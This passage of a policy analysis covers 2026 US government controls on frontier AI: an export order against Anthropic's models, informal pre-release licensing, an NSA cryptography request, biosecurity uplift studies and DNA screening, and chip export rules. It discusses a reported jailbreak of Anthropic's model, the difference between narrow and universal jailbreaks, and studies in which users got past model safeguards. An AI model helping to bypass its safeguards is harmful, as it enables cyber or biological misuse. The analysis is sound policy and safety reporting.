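- **Any use of the model.** This matches Anthropic's description of the letter, and it is the hardest to defend, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet.

The department had encouraged companies to rely on that tradition. Mayer Brown points to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department did not treat remote access to software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The letter also relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence services. That rule names countries such as China and Russia, but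 the order also covered Canadians and Britons. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

Rozenshtein still called the legal framework plausible on its face. He thought it was stronger than the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which arose from a dispute over military uses of the company's models.

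The department relaxed the order in stages. A second letter on 26 June let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It did not mention Fable 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available abroad again the next day with tighter safeguards, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

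### A cyber weapon or a routine repair

Sacks gave the government's account. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Sacks, it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and when Anthropic refused, they reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort.

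Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic had checked that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same.

The disagreement depends heavily on the difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak gets the model to give some forbidden help in particular circumstances, while a universal one unlocks most of what the safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic conceded that every company's models were vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. Its strategy was to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find and to watch for attempts, which is why it had begun to keep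 Fable customers' data for 30 days. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of trying. It also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop new releases across the whole industry.

The letter is not public, and both sides had a lot at stake. The little outside evidence supports Anthropic. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that a security researcher who read the findings said the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, notes that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. A single source also told reporters that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That would be more serious, but Anthropic says officials never raised it.

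Even people who agree on the facts could disagree about the right test for controlling a model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between a test of added risk and a test of ability. Under the first, which Anthropic's defence relies on, a model needs control if it lets an enemy do something that no other available tool allows. Under the second, a model that can write working attack code needs control whatever else is on the market. Hoefer takes the case for the ability test seriously, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof of added risk may act too late. But the ability test is broad, since almost every frontier model can do something that officials might call sensitive. Hoefer also suspects that agencies will drift towards the ability test because it is easier to apply, whereas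 judging added risk would require up-to-date knowledge of every rival model.

The government's conduct in June does not fit either test well. Under the ability test, it should have restricted GPT-5.5 too, but it reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable skills. Under the added-risk test, it needed to show that the bypass unlocked abilities unique to Fable, and it has published no such evidence. Anthropic replied that other models could repair the same code. This is evidence of how serious this bypass was, but it reveals very little about what a universal bypass would unlock.

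This inconsistency made it easier to suspect a political motive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) revealed that the NSA, which is part of the same department, had used Mythos Preview in April despite the Pentagon's quarrel with the company. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* concludes that if officials can use safety measures as leverage over companies, the public should examine those measures for their effect on democracy as well as their technical merit. Allies of the administration denied that the quarrel had played any part.

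Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, but under a statute and with clear procedures. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders two days before the letter arrived.

### How requests became licences

On 26 June, OpenAI also limited a model release. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but it showed the model to the government first and, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners whose names officials knew. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced this as "Bad news". *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, quotes the company as saying it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". Axios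 reported the approval on 8 July, 12 days after the preview.

No official had ordered OpenAI to do anything. The Center for American Progress argues that the company complied because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center calls the result de facto licensing, meaning companies wait for an approval that no law formally requires. The episode also counts against the theory that the administration was only retaliating against Anthropic, since OpenAI had a better relationship with the administration and faced a restriction too. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order after its launch.

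Critics on the right agreed. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argues that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get its licence. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the system a "shadow AI policy". A published rule would tell a developer which tests to pass and let it plan a launch date, but under the unwritten system it has to ask, and an official can give a different answer each time.

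"Licensing" is arguably too strong a word. A company that ignored a request would break no law, and the government would have to find a legal power to use against it, perhaps the contested one it used in June. Refusing is therefore possible but expensive, especially for a company with foreign customers or federal contracts.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that in mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether a participating company could also share its model with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress, where Conner works, says officials could abuse this secrecy, for example by naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee, and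 telling nobody.

The NSA has become central to the system. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). In December, VandeHei wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which he did not name. If he is right, the GPT-5.6 episode was unusual mainly because OpenAI discussed it publicly.

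VandeHei, who mostly approves, considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models by attacking them. The Brennan Center had noted that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that shares in the testing, had lost a third of its staff.

### Defenders and allies who lost access

The June order took Mythos 5 away from some of the people using it to protect American networks, including NSA analysts, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency may have kept earlier versions. Its red teams, which break into the government's own systems to find weaknesses, reportedly lost the model because their permission came through Project Glasswing.

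Those tests had led to an alarming claim by Senator Mark Warner, who said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An editor at The Economist later reported, citing an American official, that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks. A careful agency should run such tests, and the order interrupted them.

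Allies fared worse. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the bodies best able to judge how dangerous Mythos was, also lost access, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries ten days before the order. Companies that used Fable in their daily work had to stop mid-task. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

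Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, disputes the idea that Washington had aimed a "kill switch" at Europe. He reads the order as a response to a security problem, whether justified or excessive. He seems right about the motive, but a hospital that loses a tool is no better off because it wasn't the target, and a government planning its cyber defences has to consider what the United States could do next time.

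Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most countries have no complete answer to this. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and few other states could afford to keep up. But they can run open-weight models on their own machines, where no foreign official can turn them off.

But attackers can run them too. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. British and American government testers compared it with the best closed models. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test with 41 recent flaws in browser software, it never gained full control, while the best closed models did so about 20 times.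 Kimi K3's built-in safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

These results partly support both sides of the June dispute. Fable's makers could fairly say that parts of its hacking ability were spreading, but the best closed models still had a clear lead on the hardest tasks. A government that limits those models can keep the strongest tools from criminals for perhaps a matter of months. Whether that is worth the disruption depends on how much defenders fix in the meantime, and they fix less if they lose the same tools.

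A more selective approach would give defenders access before everyone else. Anthropic moved in this direction in October with three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply to use models with fewer blocks on hacking tasks (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026)). This reduces what defenders lose from restrictions, but someone still has to decide who counts as a defender. Under the government's framework, officials help make that decision.

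### The request to pause cryptography research

All of these measures concerned finished models and who could use them. In December, news reports described an attempt to limit research itself. Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. If a researcher finds a faster method, keeping the AI model off the market does not contain the danger, because someone could steal or rediscover the method. A software update cannot repair the mathematics, so users have to move to a different kind of encryption, which can take years.

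On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

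The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had some weeks earlier asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to stay within a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei added that the companies had been talking to the government since the summer, and that Google was involved to a lesser extent. He wrote that they had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and finish it.

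Both accounts of the request rely on unnamed sources, and VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Even as reported, the request covered a single subject and left companies free to train better models. Because it was only a request, it also falls just short of a restriction in the strict sense. But it concerned discoveries that nobody had yet made, whereas American officials who tried to control encryption in the 1990s were concerned with existing software.

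OpenAI and Anthropic answered on 5 December with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, were unaffected. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and named no affected system.

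In the statement, the companies neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause. They defended the research instead, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. That argument is strongest if rivals are close behind. If they are years away, a pause could give banks and governments time to replace their encryption before anyone knows how to break it. Outsiders cannot tell how close rivals are, because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

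Both companies did accept some limits. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They plan to finish moving their systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They are also adding safeguards to the models they sell and the ones they use internally, to keep them from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

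## Biosecurity: how fear of engineered pathogens shapes rules on AI

Hacking takes little more than a computer, but starting an epidemic also takes biological materials, equipment and laboratory skill. AI can give advice about these but doesn't supply them. Governments can therefore regulate steps other than the use of AI models, and the two federal policies that the United States adopted against engineered pathogens in 2026 apply to laboratories and buyers of synthetic DNA. AI companies set most of the limits on what their models will tell a would-be attacker.

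### From intention to attack

Someone who intends to cause an outbreak has to get through about five steps.

1. **Knowledge.** The attacker has to choose a pathogen and learn how scientists handle it. A general-purpose model can explain the literature and answer questions, so AI probably helps most here.
2. **Materials.** The attacker needs the pathogen, or the DNA to make it, and suitable equipment. No model can provide these, and sellers can refuse.
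3. **Laboratory skill.** Much of this comes only with practice. A model can suggest why an experiment failed, but a person still has to carry out the next attempt.
4. **Production.** The attacker has to make enough of the pathogen. Automated laboratories could eventually reduce the need for human hands.
5. **Spread.** The disease has to reach people and pass between them. NTI's *How to prevent AI-enabled bioterrorism*, from a think tank on nuclear and biological threats, warns that biological design tools might help someone make a pathogen more transmissible or harder to treat. These tools are specialised AI models trained on biological data.

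An attack fails if any step fails. If each *p* is the chance of completing a step after the ones before it, the chance of a successful attack is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

Suppose, for illustration, that every chance is 20 percent, which makes *P* about 1 in 3,100. A model that raised the chance of getting the knowledge to 80 percent would make an attack four times as likely. DNA suppliers could cancel that increase by turning away enough orders to cut the chance of getting the materials from 20 to 5 percent. If the chance of getting the knowledge were already 80 percent, even a model that taught it perfectly could raise *P* by only a quarter. Help at several steps at once is more worrying because the gains multiply. Doubling the chances at three steps makes an attack eight times as likely, and easier steps might also tempt more people to try.

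A regulator should therefore look for a step that attackers can't easily avoid and that officials can police cheaply. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) describe synthetic DNA as an outstanding chokepoint of this kind in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) also places the main remaining barrier between designing a pathogen and making it in a laboratory. Panjabi argues that a model that can write a research protocol for a pathogen is no substitute for a person who can create it.

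AI is also only one of the factors lowering the barriers to engineering pathogens. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), lists cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation alongside AI advice and AI design. A halt to frontier training would not make DNA synthesis more expensive.

### What the experiments found

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from AI, compared with other available tools. To measure it, they need a comparison group with ordinary internet access.

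*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. They had a fully equipped laboratory but received only safety training and a session on using AI. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

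Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Because just nine people succeeded, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate relative to the internet group's ran from about a quarter to 2.6 times.

The partial results favoured AI a little. In the task of growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people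 had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

The participants' experience helps explain the weak result. The models often gave wrong answers in the task that involved analysing genetic sequences, and AI users trusted the tools less as the weeks passed. Meanwhile, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

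Computer-based work produced a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could.

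The two results are compatible, because someone using AI can correctly answer a question about an experiment and still fail when carrying it out. Together, they suggest that in 2025 AI had made the knowledge step much easier and the laboratory step perhaps slightly easier. Both teams tested models that are now well over a year old, so their figures probably understate how much current models can help. A written test cannot measure the size of that change, so repeating the laboratory trial would be more informative.

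Earlier studies found less cause for concern. In January 2024, RAND concluded that the language models of the time did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave experts and students at most a mild advantage in accuracy. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, presented these results as a reversal by experts who had predicted "horrifyingly easy" bioterrorism a year earlier.

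### Why companies added safeguards in 2025

In its own later trials, Anthropic had novices work with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 for extended periods on tasks related to acquiring a bioweapon. Zhang and colleagues report that the trials showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of precautions. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for using very small samples, sometimes 8 to 10 people.

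Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with stronger protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these measures, but could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took the same precautionary approach to ChatGPT agent two months later. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers added safeguards in 2025 after tests failed to rule out that their models could meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

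Anthropic and OpenAI made these decisions because they could not show that their models were safe, whereas an official who wants to restrict a product normally has to show that it is harmful. Both companies restricted what customers could get from finished models, but neither stopped training.

The safeguards' effectiveness is hard to judge. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' protections. However, Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study and only 11 percent of participants used it, so this figure mostly describes older models.

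More recently, Anthropic disclosed five cases of people misusing its models for biology. One involved a researcher studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. The company banned the accounts. Panjabi finds that readers of such reports conclude either that AI has made biological weapons frighteningly accessible or that the safeguards worked. He thinks it is more useful to ask what the model could and could not have helped the researcher do, which the disclosure leaves open.

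### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it to a requested sequence. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Some laboratories now own benchtop machines that make DNA, so they can produce it without placing an order that a supplier would screen.

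*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American screening to voluntary guidance in 2010. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made screening a condition of federal funding. The White House published the detailed rules in April 2024, and ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes them. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, directing agencies to revise or replace the rules by August.

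They missed the deadline by 15 months, and a lack of staff may have been one reason. About 30 people worked in the White House biosecurity team at the end of Biden's term, but at times under Trump no official handled the subject full-time, according to a Washington Post report summarised by Darth Sahara (2026) in *США усиливают биобезопасность из-за риска применения ИИ для создания патогенов*. In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that the administration was reviving this work because of growing fears about AI.

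The replacement came on 5 November 2026, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out how it works:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- A certified supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Under the 2024 rules the minimum was at first 200, according to guidance from Rutgers University.
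- The supplier must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years, up from three.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

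Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, but he doubts that NIST will get enough money for the job. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that the policy covers only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University added that it exempts the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA.

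The gap for private buyers is the most serious of these because a terrorist is unlikely to have a federal research grant. Suppliers that sell to both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone for convenience, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House both address screening, and NTI wants Congress to merge them into a law that covers every supplier.

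Such a law would have unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announces an open letter signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. The AI companies have an interest in a rule that puts the checks in another industry. The DNA companies would bear the cost but support the rule too, partly because firms that do the checks now have to compete with firms that skip them.

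Screening has to reach foreign suppliers too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread through trade, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell to American customers. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

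### Limits on pathogen research

Executive Order 14292 also suspended federal funding for experiments that might make pathogens more dangerous, known as dangerous gain-of-function research. The government had paused some of this funding from 2014 to 2017. The permanent rules are in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. The National Institutes of Health announced them on 28 July in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and called the ban the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

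The policy bans federal funding for research on a biological agent if the research has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, and recreating an extinct pathogen. If a proposal might fall into this category, an independent board reviews it, normally within 90 days. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that the ban did not apply. As with DNA screening, violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

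Private research is again mostly outside the rules. Universities and companies that take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind, but the government only encourages everyone else to follow similar procedures. A complete ban would need an act of Congress, according to a footnote.

The policy is lenient on AI. It allows purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a list of security concerns. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent in a laboratory. The White House will also set up a group of agencies to monitor AI developments. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with a ban on funding. Officials thus draw the line between computational design and laboratory work,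 where Panjabi also sees the main barrier.

Scientists disagree about whether the ban covers the right experiments. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, worries that in practice the policy could be either too loose or too strict. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports his view, and also that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. Critics quoted there doubt that stopping such work makes anyone safer. Infectious disease specialists also fear that the limits will leave countries less prepared for natural outbreaks, as Martonicz (2026) describes in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*

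### Biological data, design tools and model tests

Biological design tools fit poorly into rules written for chatbots. They need far less computation than general models, and NTI warned that a regulator who looks only at training computation might notice them too late. Biden's order had set a lower compute threshold for biological models, but that threshold lapsed with the order.

NTI proposed that regulators also consider the amount and kind of biological data that go into a tool. It suggested checking users' requests and limiting access to people with a legitimate need. Developers can also withhold data from a model. When the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its DNA model Evo 2, it voluntarily left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues make separate recommendations for biological data and for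 biological AI tools. These are distinct problems because a hazardous dataset can be useful to any number of future models.

The main legal duties concerning biological risks from general-purpose models come from the state and EU laws. The federal voluntary review of June 2026 selects models by their hacking ability, so a model with modest hacking ability could fall outside it however much information about viruses it could provide. The White House Accord on Superintelligence, which Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed on 6 October, mentions biosecurity but is also voluntary. Panjabi objects that it leaves companies to decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

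| Measure | Who must comply | Effect on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening policy, November 2026 | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want their business | None |
| Pathogen research policy, July 2026 | Researchers and institutions with federal life-science funding | None |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above its compute and revenue thresholds | Risk assessment and published reports, but no power to stop it |
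| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models in Europe | Evaluation and risk reduction, with a power to restrict or withdraw it |
| White House accord, October 2026 | Nobody | Whatever the company chooses |
| Company safeguards since 2025 | Nobody, apart from promises that a law such as SB 53 enforces | Filters on answers and tighter security |

None of these measures limits the general training of more capable models. Withholding biological data comes closest, but it changes what a model learns without preventing a developer from building a larger one.

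### Would the danger justify stopping training?

The case for stopping begins with the fact that an epidemic can't be undone, whereas a bank can refund stolen money. Open-weight models can't be recalled after release either, and users can try to remove their safeguards. If biological skills spread to these models as hacking skills did with Kimi K3, filters at a few American companies would help only until an open-weight model caught up. Developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, so a government that waits for proof of danger may have to get it from an existing model or an outbreak.

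This argument supports some restrictions better than others. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models, with strong protection against theft, would deal with much of the problem, because a terrorist cannot use a model that stays on its developer's servers and refuses to help. A government would need to ban training only if it expected the weights to leak or the filters to fail. Even then, a ban in one country would not bind developers in another, and an attacker could use a foreign model.

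Screening DNA orders works against attackers whichever AI model they use, if any. It is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up better AI. Current American policy has large gaps, but Congress could close the one for private buyers without regulating AI. It would be odd to stop frontier training for fear of engineered pathogens while letting some companies sell DNA without screening orders. But screening does not cover every route to a pathogen, and Gronvall would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against natural outbreaks too.

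A halt to large training runs would also be poorly targeted, because it would stop general-purpose models with no special role in biology while many specialised design tools could continue. NTI takes AI-enabled bioterrorism seriously, but it judged a general halt unlikely to be politically feasible or desirable because of AI's benefits, which include help with designing vaccines. The suspended tuberculosis projects are a small example of how an overly broad rule can harm medical research.

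ITIF used the null results of 2024 to warn against premature regulation. It argued that the early proposals would have seriously stifled innovation without addressing the biological danger, and that banning open-source language models would have been a severe overreaction. It preferred biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses. Its warning about timing now looks weaker, because RAND had assessed only the models available at the time, and within about sixteen months Anthropic could no longer rule out serious help from its newest model. But the American government has largely followed ITIF's advice on what to regulate, and the weak results of the laboratory trial give that choice some support.

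Panjabi offers a way to act neither too early nor too late, which is to agree on triggers in advance. In 2023, bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi told him to wait, because his team had already settled on sustained transmission between people as its trigger, and hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases. He wants similar triggers for AI, each paired with an action:

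- Evidence that someone without advanced expertise used AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement. This calls for independent testing of models before release.
- An order for a dangerous AI-generated sequence, from a DNA supplier or an automated laboratory. This calls for watermarks and tracing tools in biological design systems.
- Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. This calls for wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop machines.

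Several of the paired actions have to come before their triggers. Officials could hardly recognise an AI-generated sequence unless the watermarks already existed, and independent testing is one way to find out that novices are solving expert problems. None of the actions stops training, but Panjabi's method could still support a stronger measure if officials chose a result that would justify it. For example, they could repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues with each new generation of models, and agree beforehand how much more often the AI group would have to succeed before a developer had to withhold a model's weights or pause the training of its successor.

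## Military concerns: holding back rivals while speeding up at home

The US government has responded to fears of hackers and engineered pathogens mostly by restricting finished models, laboratories and DNA orders. Because it fears a military rival, it has also restricted training, but only China's. Since October 2022 it has tried to keep China from getting the chips that developers need for frontier models, while American companies buy as many as they can.

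Governments have three different military reasons to intervene in AI, and they affect its development differently.

| Motive | Example | What the government restricts | Likely effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying AI to a rival | US chip controls | Foreign companies' computing power | Slower in the rival country |
| Limiting AI in weapons | UN talks on autonomous weapons | One military use | Little or none |
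| Securing the state's own supply | Proposals for a state-run AI project | Foreign suppliers, sometimes private competitors for chips | Usually faster at home |

Holding back Chinese developers delays when a second country reaches a given level of AI, but has a limited effect on when anyone first reaches it. That date still depends on American companies, which built every frontier model between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's capabilities index.

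### From the first chip controls to the rule on remote access

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, introduced the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. They covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, soon offered Chinese customers the H800, which matched its flagship H100 in AI calculations but had slower connections, so the rule did not cover it. BIS extended the controls to the H800 a year later. By then Chinese developers had bought H800s legally, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them in about two months, according to its technical report on the model (2024).

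In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to the whole world. Close allies would have faced few limits, most other countries would have had quotas, and China would have remained shut out. The rule also created export controls on the weights of some models. Industry and allied governments protested, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest controls by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. For the next year and a half, companies could not be sure which parts of it still applied.

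President Trump's policy on chip sales to China also changed several times. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in the summer it allowed them again. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. That deal is hard to reconcile with the view that every such chip is a military danger.

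The November 2026 rule went the other way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, gives its purpose as preventing companies from avoiding the existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, and Morrison Foerster describe four main changes:

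- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries of such companies count too.
- Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt.
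- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a controlled data-centre chip.
- BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights.

The last change, which deleted a published rule about models, seems inconsistent with the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June. That order, sent by private letter five months earlier, had placed controls on two models.

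### How a control works

BIS measures a chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = (\text{trillions of operations per second}) \times (\text{bits per number})$$

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The main limit for a single chip is 4,800, just below the 4,992 of Nvidia's older A100.

A company that wants to export a chip above the limit goes through roughly four steps:

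1. It works out the chip's performance and its export category.
2. It checks the destination, the buyer and the buyer's ultimate parent company.
3. It asks who will use the chip and for what. The exporter can't escape responsibility by ignoring obvious warning signs.
4. If the rules call for a licence, it applies to BIS, which can refuse or attach conditions.

The new rule extends the third step beyond the original sale. A data centre that begins serving Chinese customers on a large scale may need a licence, even if its owner had no part in importing the chips and even if a foreign manufacturer built them into its own servers. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

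"Significant" computing power means more than 12 million TPP at one data centre, or across several that work together as one. That is about 760 H100s:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

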